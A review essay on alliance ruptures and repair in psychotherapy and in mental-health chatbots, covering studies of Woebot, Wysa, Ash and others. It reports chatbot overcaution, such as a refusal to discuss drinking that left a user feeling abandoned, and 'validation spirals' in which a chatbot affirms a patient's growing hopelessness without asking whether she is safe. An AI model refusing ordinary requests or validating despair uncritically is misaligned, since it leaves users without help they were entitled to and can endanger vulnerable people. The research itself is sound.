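Clients who are already recovering may repair ruptures more easily, just as they may come to like their therapists more. Suppose Ben began to sleep properly in week three, when his mother came to stay. He was in a forgiving mood when he and his therapist fell out in week four, and they soon made up. Carla, who was still sleeping four hours a night, might have found it harder to forgive her therapist.

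The risk is greatest when researchers measure repair over the whole of therapy, because by then much of the improvement has already happened. Schenk and colleagues report that in the larger meta-analysis, the correlation between repair and outcome was 0.38 when repair was assessed over the full course of treatment, but 0.13, not quite statistically significant, when it was assessed only in early sessions.

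Schenk and colleagues find it encouraging that repair predicts outcome more strongly in later sessions. They think early sessions mostly reflect what the client brought with her, while later ones reflect what she and the therapist have built. But the same pattern would appear if recovery made repair easier. Early sessions are a cleaner test of whether repair predicts improvement because they come before most of it, and in those sessions repair accounts for less than 2% of the differences in outcome.

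Babl and colleagues raise the same worry about ruptures, since clients who are doing badly may be more likely to have them. Most of the studies they pooled measured ruptures and outcome without establishing which changed first.

Researchers can address this by following patients from session to session. If they know how a patient felt before a rupture, they can check whether the rupture and its repair predict how he feels afterwards, after accounting for how he felt before. Rubel and colleagues did this and found that ruptures still predicted later symptoms, so the link is not merely a by-product of how ill patients already were. It could still be the result of a bad week. A patient whose landlord has just given him notice may be short with his therapist on Tuesday and more depressed the following Tuesday. Rubel and colleagues caution against reading their results as cause and effect for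 this kind of reason.

The link between repair and later symptoms did not survive the same treatment.

### Traits and changes within a person

Some people easily get past conflicts with friends. They will probably repair ruptures with any reasonably competent therapist, and they may also recover from depression more quickly because they have friends. Repair and recovery would then go together because both depend on the client's ability to get past conflict.

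Zilcha-Mano and Muran distinguish two components of the alliance. The trait-like component is a client's general ability to form satisfying relationships, which she brings to therapy. The state-like component is the rise and fall of her alliance with her therapist. Only changes in the state-like component could show that something the therapist did has helped.

In Strauss and colleagues' study, clients with repaired ruptures improved more in depression and in personality problems, with correlations of about 0.4 and 0.5. But according to Schenk and colleagues, clients whose personality problems were more severe before therapy had fewer repaired ruptures (0.43). Severity could therefore explain why some clients did not repair their ruptures or recover.

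Researchers separate a client's stable traits from changes over time by comparing the same client at different times. Suppose Ben has two ruptures, one in March that he and his therapist repair the same day and one in June that they don't. If repair helps, he should be better off in the week after the March rupture than in the week after the June one, regardless of his traits. This is a within-person comparison. All the meta-analyses of repair rely on between-person comparisons, such as comparing Ben with another client.

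Comparing different patients and comparing one patient's sessions can give different, even opposite, answers. Patients who often had ruptures that both they and their therapists noticed had especially poor alliances overall. Yet when Rubel and colleagues compared sessions of the same patient, the alliance held up better after a rupture that both had noticed than after one that only the patient or only the therapist had noticed.

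This is the closest the within-person data come to supporting repair. A therapist who has noticed a rupture can address it at the next session, and by the end of that session the patient's view of the alliance has partly recovered. There was no similar benefit for symptoms. Patients also rated how fully each rupture had been resolved by the end of the session. Rubel and colleagues found that when a patient rated a rupture as better resolved than was average for her, she did not go on to have fewer symptoms (0.01) or a stronger alliance (0.00).

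A result that close to zero is unlikely to come from too little data, because these patients reported 3,320 ruptures and the margin of error is only a few hundredths either way. The extent of repair also varied, with patients judging 49% of the ruptures not resolved at all, 8% fully resolved, and the rest in between.

The measure was a single question and, like the rest of the PSQ, depends on the patient's candour. Rubel and colleagues also looked only one session ahead, though some ruptures take more than a session to repair. They suggest that observers rate the repairs in a future study, but this would take at least an hour for each hour of therapy, and their own study covered 38,994 sessions.

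Smaller studies of people with borderline personality disorder used observers but had few participants, and their results are no more consistent. Gersh and colleagues found that clients with more repairs late in therapy improved more in their symptoms (0.67). In Schenk's own sample of ten adolescents, those who dropped out had more ruptures per session than those who finished, but their therapists made as many repair attempts per rupture. Boritz and colleagues found that withdrawal ruptures kept recurring in clients who did not recover, however well client and therapist had resolved them in the previous session. Daly and colleagues compared three adolescents who recovered with three who did not, and found that the therapists of those who recovered got further through the steps of a repair, from acknowledging the rupture to agreeing on what to do differently.

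Clients who repair their ruptures do better, on average, than other clients, but no large study has shown that the same client does better after her repaired ruptures than after her unrepaired ones. For the woman who came back to her chatbot, the repair might therefore be a hopeful sign about her, since she is someone who corrects a misunderstanding and carries on, but it would not show that the chatbot had helped her.

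### Training therapists to repair

Researchers can test whether repair causes improvement by changing how well therapists do it. Several teams have trained or supervised therapists to recognise and repair ruptures, then looked at how their patients fared.

Safran and colleagues found eight such studies, with 376 patients. Patients improved a great deal between the start and end of therapy (a correlation of 0.65), but patients usually do, whoever treats them. In the seven studies with a comparison group, the advantage of training was only 0.15. One of the seven compared trained therapists with no therapy (a waiting list), and without that study the advantage was 0.11, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.21.

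Eubanks and colleagues repeated the analysis with six studies and 276 trainees or supervisees. The correlation was again 0.11, but the interval now ran from −0.09 to 0.30, so it was not statistically significant. The newer analysis does not overturn the older one, because the estimate is the same, but it leaves us less sure that the correlation isn't zero. The same rough conversion as before would give success rates of 55.5% against 44.5%.

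Repairing ruptures could have a large effect on outcomes even if training therapists to do it has a small one. Training may fail to teach the skill. In the Vanderbilt II project, one of the studies, some of the therapists' skills got worse after training, and most of the therapists never reached basic competence in the therapy they were learning. Untrained therapists in the comparison groups also repair ruptures, some of them very well, so a trial of training tests whether a course adds anything to what ordinary therapists already do.

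In 2005 Muran, Safran and colleagues published a trial of brief relational therapy, which they had built around exploring ruptures. Outcomes for the 33 patients who received it were practically the same as for the 51 who received either CBT or short-term psychodynamic therapy (a difference of 0.02). All the patients had personality disorders, so the comparison should have favoured brief relational therapy if Zilcha-Mano and Muran are right that rupture work matters most for these clients.

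Eubanks and colleagues found that training had larger effects when fewer of the patients had personality disorders, when the treatment was brief, and when the training was closer to CBT than to psychodynamic therapy. This pattern fits poorly with the theory that repair heals people with troubled relationships. Boswell and colleagues, who want therapists to learn repair as one of several flexible skills, stress the CBT result, which makes practical sense. A CBT therapist who has never thought much about ruptures may gain more from a short course than a psychodynamic therapist who talks about the relationship every week. But these differences come from splitting six studies into smaller groups, so at best they suggest questions for further research.

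There is some evidence that training changes how therapists and patients behave in sessions. Muran and colleagues introduced it partway through a 30-session course of CBT, after session 8 for some therapists and session 16 for others, to compare each therapist's work before and after. Schenk and colleagues report that after training, therapists blamed and directed their patients less, and patients spoke up more. Patients who spoke up more tended to have better outcomes.

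A small experiment by Safran and colleagues came closer to testing repair on the people who needed it. They used session ratings to identify patients in CBT or psychodynamic therapy whose treatment seemed likely to fail, and offered them a change of treatment. They randomly assigned those who accepted to either the therapy built around ruptures or the other standard treatment. Patients who moved to the rupture-focused therapy were significantly more likely to stay in treatment. Both groups changed treatments, so a fresh start alone can't explain the difference. However, staying in therapy is a narrower result than recovering, and the experiment only offered the change to patients whose therapy was already in trouble.

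## What alliance scores given to a chatbot measure

The argument about the woman and her chatbot assumes that people form something like a working alliance with a program. Researchers have mostly tested this by giving users the WAI-SR with the chatbot's name in place of "therapist". Users tend to rate chatbots about as highly as clients rate human therapists. In several studies, users who gave higher ratings also improved more, though it is less clear what they were rating.

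### How high the scores are

Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021) published the first alliance scores for a mental-health chatbot, Woebot, in *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*. All five authors worked for Woebot Health, which made the chatbot. Of 177,212 adults who signed up during two periods in 2019 and 2020, 36,070 completed the WAI-SR within five days of starting. They gave Woebot an average of 3.36 out of 5 overall and 3.84 on the bond subscale. The researchers compared the bond score with scores of 4.0 from a study of individual therapy and 3.8 from a study of group therapy.

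This comparison does not fully support the paper's title. The group therapy was a treatment for chronic tinnitus, and its score came from 26 people. The clients of human therapists answered two to eight weeks into treatment, whereas Woebot's users answered in their first few days, and only a fifth of those eligible did so. Users who found the app useless in those first days were unlikely to answer twelve questions about it. The comparison is also based on the bond score, which was Woebot's highest. Users gave it 3.25 for goals and 2.99 for tasks, and the lowest-scoring item (2.53) was about being clearer on how they might change.

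*Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022) also measured the alliance users reported with a chatbot. Two of the four authors worked for the company that makes Wysa. They invited 67,215 new users and analysed the answers of the 1,205 who completed the questionnaire and had enough symptoms of anxiety or depression to qualify. Within five days of installing the app, these users gave Wysa average scores of 3.64 overall and 3.98 on the bond. Wysa still relied on scripted replies, so a chatbot can score this well without generating its own sentences.

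Therabot's makers made a similar comparison for a language model. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list. Therabot's users sent it an average of 260 messages. According to *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, the National Elf Service's commentary on the trial, the team judged the alliance comparable to that in a sample of psychotherapy outpatients. The waiting-list group had no helper to rate, so this comparison also relied on other people's published scores.

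Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* describes the result in terms of trust, which participants reported at a level comparable to trust in a human professional. Michael Heinz and Nicholas Jacobson, who led the trial, were testing their own software. An alliance score can show that participants trusted Therabot, but a user can give the highest score to a chatbot that would fail her in a crisis.

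The highest scores come from Ash, a purpose-built chatbot that the New York company Slingshot AI trained on more than 900,000 hours of anonymised mental-health transcripts. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 US adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety. In week 6, participants gave Ash an average alliance score of 3.96. Three of the five authors are current or former Slingshot AI employees, one holds advisor shares, and one has had a research grant from the company. The study had no control group and excluded anyone who never completed a follow-up questionnaire.

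Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues (2026) provide a useful comparison from outside mental-health care in *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention*. They studied CanRelax, a relaxation app for adults with cancer that some of them had helped to build. Its weekly coaching comes from Lumy, a rule-based conversational agent with no language model.

| Chatbot | Source of its replies | When users answered | People in the study | Overall | Bond | Goals | Tasks |
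|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot | Scripts | First 5 days | 36,070 | 3.36 | 3.84 | 3.25 | 2.99 |
| Wysa | Scripts | First 5 days | 1,205 | 3.64 | 3.98 | 3.62 | 3.33 |
| CanRelax | Rules | Week 4 | 117 | 3.43 | 4.04 | 3.46 | 2.79 |
| Ash | Language model | Week 6 | 299 | 3.96 | 4.09 | 3.97 | 3.81 |

In all four studies, users scored the bond highest and the tasks lowest. Many evidently felt more warmth towards the program than confidence in its exercises. The gap was smallest for Ash, possibly because a language model can fit an exercise to what the user has just told it, or because people who doubted Ash's methods had stopped answering by week 6.

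### Whether they rise

An alliance with a therapist develops over time, so researchers have looked for rising scores among chatbot users too. Beatty and colleagues asked Wysa's users to repeat the questionnaire after three days, and 226 did. The average was now 3.75, which the researchers describe as an improvement, although the difference was not statistically significant.

The clearest rise is in Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026). *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* studied 1,284 people who began using Ash in the first half of 2026. Three of the paper's four authors list Slingshot AI as their affiliation. Users rated a single goals item, "Ash and I are working towards mutually agreed upon goals", instead of the whole WAI-SR. The average rose from 3.38 to 3.64 in four weeks, a fifth of a standard deviation. Users could first answer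 only after finishing a session, so the "baseline" was already an early impression of Ash.

The analysis includes only people who answered both times, and they used Ash often. Half of them used it on at least 19 of the 28 days, and the median time in the app was about 39 hours, although some of that was probably idle. People who used Ash more tended to rate the alliance higher in week 4 than others who had started with the same score. The link was weak, with each measure of use accounting for about 2% of the variation. Cause could also go in either direction, because people spend longer with a program they already like.

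The forms for Woebot and Wysa include the same goals item, so the scores can be roughly compared. Woebot's users gave it 3.54 in their first five days, and Wysa's gave it 3.77. Ash's users rated their agreement on goals slightly lower after four weeks with a chatbot that runs on a language model than Wysa's users did after a few days with a scripted one. The samples differ too much to rank the three products, but the scores differ so little that they are unlikely to be a good measure of what each can do.

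Most people also never reach a fourth week. In *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users*, Wolfe, Su and colleagues (2026) grouped Ash's users by how they behaved in the app, and the largest group, 52.2%, dropped out early. Only 11,437 of the 102,684 rated the alliance at the start. An average rating of Ash therefore describes only the minority who chose to give one, and by week 4 it describes an even smaller group who had also stayed.

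### Whether users who give higher scores improve more

There is now some evidence that alliance scores for chatbots predict outcomes. Hull and colleagues found that Ash's users who rated the alliance higher in week 2 had improved more by week 6 on the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, two short self-report questionnaires for depression and anxiety. The alliance accounted for 9% of the variation in depression and 11% in anxiety, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.3, much the same as in human therapy. Wolfe and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the pilot, again found that a higher alliance predicted improvement in depression, but only 298 people had provided depression scores both at the start and three weeks later.

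As with human therapists, early improvement could explain part of the link. Hull and colleagues also classed 57% of participants as non-responders, based on their course over ten weeks, even though the average alliance rating was high (3.96 in week 6).

The largest trial, reported in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues), randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to twelve weeks with a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. Anxiety fell by about 2 points more in the chatbot group than in either of the others, on a scale from 0 to 21. The advantage over group therapy (2.17) was almost the same as the advantage over waiting (2.15), so group therapy in this trial reduced anxiety no more than waiting did and was a weak comparison. Depression fell by 2 points more with Kai than on the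 waiting list, and symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

Students who perceived a stronger alliance with Kai used it more (standardised coefficient 0.31) and had a larger drop in symptoms (−0.58). The second coefficient looks very large beside the correlations from human therapy, but they aren't directly comparable because it comes from a model with several linked variables. Random assignment doesn't help to interpret the coefficient either, because assignment determined only which students got Kai, not how strong an alliance they formed.

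Schläpfer and colleagues took more precautions, measuring the alliance in week 4 and distress in week 10 and adjusting for the patient's initial distress, age, sex and expectations of the app. Patients with a stronger alliance were slightly less distressed (a correlation of −0.18, with an interval that just reaches zero). Those who expected more from CanRelax before opening it also reported a stronger alliance, so part of a score may be optimism that the user already had. Schläpfer and colleagues note that the Therabot team also had alliance data but had not explored whether it predicted outcome.

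These results all point in the same direction, and the link is mostly about as strong as one would expect from human therapy. But like most research on therapists, the studies compare different users with each other rather than the same user at different times.

### What users mean by the bond

The WAI-SR's bond items are written as if the other party has attitudes towards the client. Wysa users rated "I believe Wysa likes me" 3.72, and Woebot users rated the equivalent item 3.89. The highest-scoring item for both chatbots was about mutual respect, at 4.40 for Wysa and 4.20 for Woebot. Woebot's scripts present it as a robot with robot friends, so its users almost certainly knew they were talking to a program.

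Some users may believe that the program cares about them. One wrote to Wysa, "You're the only person that helps me and listens to my problems". Others probably answer as if they were describing a character, or take the question to be about manners. The woman who argued with her chatbot about her sister might well give it 5 for respect, meaning that it was polite, didn't judge her and corrected itself when she objected. All of that would be true even if the chatbot didn't respect her. A score of 5 doesn't show which of these a user had in mind.

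When the therapist is human, researchers can ask both the client and the therapist to rate the alliance. *CARE* (2026), a paper on estimating clients' alliance ratings with language models, describes the client's and counsellor's forms as nearly identical apart from the grammatical subject. The counsellor's form is valuable because the two people notice different things. In the clinic that Rubel and colleagues studied, therapists reported tension about four times as often as patients did. A language model could fill in the counsellor's form, but there is no good reason to treat its answers as a second party's experience of the relationship.

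A respondent can also decide that an item makes no sense. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), clinicians played patients in single diagnostic interviews with language models, then completed the WAI-SR, where they could mark any item "not applicable". In 50 of 120 interviews, they marked every item that way. They commented that questions about working on goals over time don't suit a single intake interview. Tiredness probably doesn't explain this, because they went on to complete several longer forms. Ordinary app users are a different population, but those who rated Woebot and Wysa in their first few days had little more experience to judge from. If they couldn't skip questions, their average scores would include answers to questions they thought meaningless.

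Interviews give a better idea of what the scores leave out. In *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 26 students in New Zealand to use Woebot and Wysa for two weeks each, in random order, during 2022 and 2023. Neither chatbot ran mainly on generative AI at the time. The students saved screenshots of moments that mattered to them and discussed them in weekly interviews. Eighteen described a bond, or what the researchers call a light bond, with at least one chatbot. The other eight described no bond with either, using terms like "just a tool" or a stranger.

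"Light bond" covers the hesitant students, who compared the chatbot to a friend who wasn't very close or a long-distance coach. One was surprised to miss Woebot after stopping. Students with low well-being and those with higher well-being both reported bonds, and it mattered more whether the program's manner suited the person. Some liked Wysa because it let them choose the subject, while others had nothing to say to it and preferred Woebot, which offered a topic each day. The students' accounts may overstate the bond a little, because the interviewers asked them to describe their relationship with the chatbot, and it is awkward to reply that there isn't one.

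Many questionnaire scores of 3 or 4 plausibly reflect the light bond. This is much weaker than the bond Bordin had in mind when he described a patient who hands over a record of his days in bed.

### Bond, goals and tasks

Bordin's three features don't always appear together when people describe chatbots in their own words. In *Like a Therapist, But Not*, Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026) collected 5,126 Reddit posts from 47 mental-health communities, written between November 2022 and August 2025, in which people described using AI for support or asked others about it. They used language models to label each post for its attitude to the AI and for signs of the three features. For example, a post showed task agreement if it described the AI helping with something like journalling or coping exercises.

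The researchers measured how strongly each feature was associated with a positive or negative attitude, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship). Task agreement scored 0.93, goal agreement 0.79 and the bond only 0.12. Some posters were unhappy about their strong bond with the AI, often because they felt dependent on it. Those who used AI for companionship were more likely to complain that it wasn't helping with their goals or tasks.

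The figure of 0.93 is too high to take at face value. The labels for task agreement and positive attitude partly measure the same thing, since a post saying that ChatGPT helped someone calm down before an interview is evidence of both. The analysis also excluded neutral posts and posts that didn't mention the feature in question. The model that labelled the posts made errors, and on goals it reached only 0.64 on a standard accuracy score where 1 is perfect. Reddit posts also contain no alliance scale and no record of whether anyone got better.

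But the contrast between the features is probably real, because CanRelax shows something similar with a proper questionnaire and a later outcome. Agreement on tasks (−0.20) and goals (−0.19) went with lower distress, while the bond (−0.10) had no clear relationship with it. One reason may be that at least a quarter of the patients gave Lumy the maximum on every bond item, and a score can't predict much once so many people share it. Another may be that the bond items named Lumy and the other items named the CanRelax app, so patients were rating a character on one subscale and a set of exercises on the others.

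Some researchers rely on the bond score because it seems to transfer most easily to chatbots. *Effectiveness of a Web-based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot*, a trial of a Polish chatbot called Fido, treats the goal and task items as less relevant because the user decides those matters and Fido doesn't, so it reports the bond separately alongside the total. That reasoning is sound, but in the evidence from CanRelax and Reddit, the bond is the part of the score least related to whether people feel helped.

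The Fido team's observation also raises a problem for the other two subscales. A chatbot that adopts whatever goal the user types will always score high on agreement if the user knows what she wants. Its goal scores may mostly measure how clear the user already was about her goals, and people with clear goals might well do better with any kind of help.

### Whether the concept carries over

One view is that the alliance carries over to chatbots because clients benefit from what they perceive. A therapist's private feelings can affect a client only through what he says and does. If he is bored but listens carefully and replies well, she will feel understood and benefit accordingly. Her ratings predict her progress even though nobody checks whether he likes her. On this view, it doesn't matter that Ash has no feelings, and the correlation of about 0.3 among its users is what one would expect.

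Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?*, reviewed 28 studies, twelve of them about AI chatbots. They conclude that the empathy users perceive matters more than any real capacity for empathy. They define a digital therapeutic alliance as Bordin's three features plus the user's engagement and the things that help or hinder the work, such as anonymity or technical errors. They acknowledge that none of the studies they reviewed was longitudinal.

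The perception view is persuasive about comfort but less so about trust, because a perception can predict good results only while it is tied to something that produces them. Passengers who feel that their driver is watching the road usually travel safely, because drivers who look attentive usually are. They might feel just as safe with a dummy at the wheel if its eyes were painted open. Clients' sense that their therapist understands them has presumably been reliable for a similar reason, since a therapist who doesn't follow what a client means would find it hard to hide this for months. Language models are much better at sounding as if they understand, so the same feeling may be a poorer guide to whether a chatbot does.

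The proposed definition also has a practical drawback. If engagement is part of the alliance, researchers can't test whether a good alliance keeps people engaged, because the answer is yes by definition.

Cadena, Walther and Brünahl (2026), in *From Alliance to Nexus*, argue that researchers need a different concept, a "digital therapeutic nexus" with three levels. At the informational level, a system answers questions much as a search engine does. At the supportive level, it responds warmly, asks follow-up questions and avoids confrontation. At the transformational level, it uses the client's history, challenges her when that would help, and detects and repairs ruptures.

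A chatbot can handle the same problem at any of the three levels. An informational system would have given tips on family conflict to the woman who argued with her sister. A supportive one would have sympathised and helped her plan the call, as her chatbot did once she objected. A transformational one might have asked what she hoped her sister would say, and whether it was wise to ring while she was still upset. It would then have had to deal with her irritation at being asked.

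Cadena and colleagues argue that alliance scales make sense only at the third level, because people can't truly agree on goals and tasks if one of them never disagrees. At the lower levels, they would replace Bordin's bond with "perceived alignment", agreement on goals with "goal mirroring", and agreement on tasks with adaptation to what the user asks for. They place every current system at the first or second level and consider the second the riskiest, because users there become attached to something that rarely contradicts them.

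This account explains why a goal score may mean so little when the chatbot agrees with everything. It also fits Hull and colleagues' finding that 97% of six-turn segments in Ash's transcripts contained empathic validation. But 45% also contained cognitive reappraisal, or helping someone look at a thought differently, so Ash did more than agree. These figures come from automatic classifiers and don't show how often Ash held to a point that the user had rejected. Still, they are a reason not to assign all existing chatbots to the lower two levels without looking at each one's conversations.

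The proposal has a more serious flaw for studying repair. Cadena and colleagues would have researchers classify a system first and use alliance scales only if it reaches the third level, which requires that it already repairs ruptures. A researcher who followed this rule could never measure what happens to the alliance when a chatbot fails to repair a rupture. Human therapists don't have to prove that they challenge clients before researchers use the WAI, and some of the most useful results come from therapists who challenge clients badly.

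The sensible compromise is to keep the questionnaire but draw narrower conclusions from it. A digital therapeutic alliance then means whatever alliance a user reports with a chatbot, and a score of 3.96 is evidence about her experience. Judging whether the chatbot can disagree with her, and whether she can depend on it, requires separate evidence from what it does in conversations. Cadena and colleagues also ask whether users would accept a chatbot that challenged them or leave.

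### No record of ruptures

Detecting the V-shaped pattern that researchers look for in human therapy requires each user to rate the alliance at least three times. Woebot's users and CanRelax's patients rated it once, and Van Swearingen and colleagues' users rated it twice, four weeks apart. Hull and colleagues assessed participants every two weeks during the main part of the pilot but report alliance results only from weeks 2 and 6. If the average rises by a quarter of a point, nearly everyone could have become slightly more satisfied. The same rise could also occur if some users had a serious falling-out with Ash in the second week and got over it, and others had one and never did.

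Ruptures do appear in the studies that used conversations or interviews. One student in Xu and colleagues' study wanted to leave a topic but couldn't, because none of Woebot's fixed replies allowed it. "I felt very disregarded because I didn't have a choice," the student said, but still reported a light bond with Woebot. In Bordin's terms, this was a disagreement about tasks that strained the bond, and the student could not resolve it because the program could not change course.

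Beatty and colleagues searched the Wysa conversations for certain phrases and found 212 users who expressed gratitude and 15 who complained that Wysa misunderstood them, repeated itself or replied with something that made no sense. They liken these complaints to alliance ruptures. The true number of ruptures was almost certainly higher, since a search for phrases like "not understand" finds users who confront the program but misses those who go quiet or start giving one-word answers. The search also found messages that an average score would not convey, such as one user's "Honestly, you are not really helping, so talk tomorrow."

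## Ruptures in chatbot conversations and how well language models repair them

When a scripted chatbot such as the early Woebot misunderstood someone, the failure was easy to see because the reply was irrelevant or the conversation got stuck. Lee and colleagues point out that a language model that misunderstands still produces a fluent, plausible reply. The user may feel that it missed the point without being able to find a mistake in it. Searching transcripts for complaints, as Wysa's researchers did, will probably miss many of these ruptures, so most of the evidence on them comes from asking users.

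### Generic advice, misreading and haste

Few researchers have counted these ruptures, and they have mostly counted the people affected rather than the conversations. In their Belgian survey, Bernaerts and colleagues asked about negative experiences with chatbots used for support. Thirty of the 276 members of the general public (11%) reported some. Mostly, the chatbot had misunderstood them, agreed too readily, kept returning to the same topics or given wrong information.

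Not all of these are ruptures, since a user may correct a wrong fact and carry on. The figure is also hard to turn into a rate because it covers all of a person's experience with chatbots, whether that was two conversations or two hundred. People who tried a chatbot once, disliked it and gave up also had little reason to answer a call for users.

The woman who argued with her sister got advice that would suit almost anyone with a difficult relative. People in other studies describe the same problem. In *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot trial of AI tools for learning mindfulness skills, one participant said the help wasn't personalised and that they would still choose professional counselling if necessary. Another found the chatbot a bit mechanical, "always pushing the steps forward", and thought a therapist might have paused.

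Researchers have measured the second complaint, about haste. Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, gave the same two scripts to chatbots and to 17 licensed therapists. One script was about a couple in conflict with their parents, and the other was about a depressed and socially anxious person who later mentions suicidal thoughts. On average, the chatbots made 7.4 suggestions and asked for more detail 3.4 times, while the therapists made 3.0 suggestions and asked for more detail 6.6 times.

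The chatbots also wrote about three and a half times as many words as the therapists, so they did not make more suggestions per sentence. They asked far fewer questions for the amount they wrote. The scripts were fixed, so the next message arrived whether or not anyone had asked a good question. The chatbots dated from May 2024, but clinicians have made the same complaint about models from 2026.

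A conversation can also go badly without the user complaining. In *TherapyProbe*, Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026) had a language model play patients who talked to three open-source mental-health chatbots, while a search algorithm steered each patient towards whatever made the conversation go wrong. The search found 67 ways for a conversation to fail. Six were alliance ruptures, in which the chatbot's dismissive replies or changes of subject gradually reduced the simulated patient's trust. Nineteen were what the researchers call validation spirals.

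In one of these spirals, the patient first says that nothing seems to matter any more, and the chatbot sympathises. By the twelfth turn she sees no point in continuing, and the chatbot tells her that her exhaustion is valid. It never offers another way of looking at things or asks if she is safe. An observer using the 3RS might mark her hopelessness as withdrawal, but she feels heard throughout, so she could well give the chatbot a high alliance score.

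The small number of ruptures does not mean they are rarer than spirals in real use. The algorithm's scoring gave twice as much credit for a spiral as for a rupture, so the search favored spirals. The chatbots also ran on small models that are much less capable than the assistants most people use.

### Refusals

Developers train language models to decline or steer away from some requests when the subject looks risky. These refusals can cause ruptures even when the chatbot has been attentive until then. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 Americans who used language models for mental-health support, 13 of whom had experienced a refusal. The researchers then interviewed six users and ten mental-health professionals.

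One man was chatting with a chatbot about getting older and remarked that a single drink now made him tired, though he could manage a couple when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor, and he felt that it was no longer on his side. Another user compared a refusal to losing a friend. A third felt "kind of betrayed" despite knowing that the chatbot was only a machine following safety rules.

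The interviewees distinguished hard refusals, in which the chatbot says outright that it can't help, from soft ones, in which it changes the subject. One woman felt ashamed at her first hard refusal, as if she had said something indecent, but she came to prefer them because she could tell what was happening. Soft refusals seemed gentler at first, but over time they made her unsure when the chatbot was really answering her.

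Many refusals end by recommending a doctor or a crisis line, and users often object to that too. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who turned to chatbots in a mental-health crisis, one respondent grew frustrated because the chatbot kept suggesting a helpline, and went to sleep without calling. It is unclear whether this respondent's frustration did any harm. In all, 16% of respondents went to sleep after their conversations, which the study treats as worse than getting help but a sign that the immediate danger had eased.

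In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recent mental-health concerns and had used AI for emotional support. The more severe their problems were, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate in a crisis. If this holds more widely, developers are writing escalation rules for the people least likely to welcome them.

A refusal can be right and still cause a rupture, as when a therapist declines to write a letter to a court. The user who felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help. He said he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. He got over the rupture by himself after the conversation, so a transcript would not show his recovery. The user who felt betrayed also came to accept that the response was meant to be safe, but ended up feeling that nobody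 could help. A third user switched to a different chatbot.

One professional told Tang and colleagues that her clients are often upset when she has to report that they are suicidal, because they see it as a breach of trust. She hopes to rebuild that trust afterwards, and she doubted that an AI could. In the survey, users and professionals rated refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 as the midpoint. The average was 3.49 for the first few hours and 4.07 for the longer term. On average, people thought that refusals did about as much good as harm in the long run, even though the researchers had taken the examples mostly from news reports and online complaints.

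Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, define "abrupt refusal secondary harm" as the psychological harm a chatbot does when a safety rule makes it suddenly end an emotional conversation. The harm is secondary because it comes from the safeguard rather than the person's original trouble. They reason that people who confide in a chatbot may become attached to it, much as clients do to a therapist. Professional ethics forbids therapists from abandoning clients by ending treatment without warning. A chatbot that cuts someone off could have a similar effect, often just when that person most needs support.

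Ni and Yang present this as an argument, and they have no data on how often the harm occurs or how it compares with the harm that refusals prevent. Their example is a single anonymous post by someone who had felt complete empathy from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted. The comparison with therapy is also imperfect, since a refusal usually closes one subject and leaves the user free to start again, whereas a therapist who ends treatment is no longer available. The comparison fits best for people who have nobody else to talk to, the group Ni and Yang worry about most.

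Ni and Yang propose that chatbots explain their safety limits before any crisis. When a risky subject comes up, the chatbot would acknowledge the person's distress, say in plain words that one of its rules applies, and make clear that the user has done nothing wrong. It would then offer at least two safe options and check that the user's choice suits them. Several of these steps come from the literature on rupture repair. Ni and Yang call the proposal a hypothesis for others to test. In interviews by Tang and colleagues, users preferred refusals that attributed the limit to the system, which suggests that the wording would matter. The interviews also suggest that a gentle refusal should still be recognisable as a refusal, or it will confuse people as soft refusals do.

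### Recognising a rupture in a script

A chatbot must recognise a rupture before it can repair it. Lee and colleagues tested this ability in September 2026 with their 21 scenarios, each about five turns long. Fourteen scenarios contained one rupture marker and seven contained two. The researchers grouped the 3RS's fourteen markers into six categories, such as disengagement and dissatisfaction.

Twenty-two psychologists, social workers, counsellors and trainees took part, all with at least two years of clinical or supervised experience. Each took seven scenarios, picked a category and then a marker for each one, and described how to respond. Three language models (ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, all in their slower "thinking" modes) classified all 21 scenarios. For each scenario, the models also chose one of the 3RS's ten repair strategies and wrote the chatbot's next message.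 The clinicians rated these messages from 1 (not at all effective) to 5 (most effective).

| | Matched the category | Matched the exact marker | Strategies used, out of ten | Average rating of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 100% | 90.5% | 5 | 2.88 |
| Claude | 100% | 95.2% | 8 | 3.14 |
| Gemini | 100% | 100% | 5 | 2.95 |
| Clinicians | 73.4% | 55.8% | 10 | Not rated |

In the first two columns, the models appear to recognise ruptures better than clinicians do. This may be because they only had to match a short text to the definition that had inspired it, which language models do very well. The researchers had adapted each scenario from the manual to illustrate a particular marker, and that marker was the correct answer. The models' instructions listed all fourteen markers with definitions quoted from the same manual.

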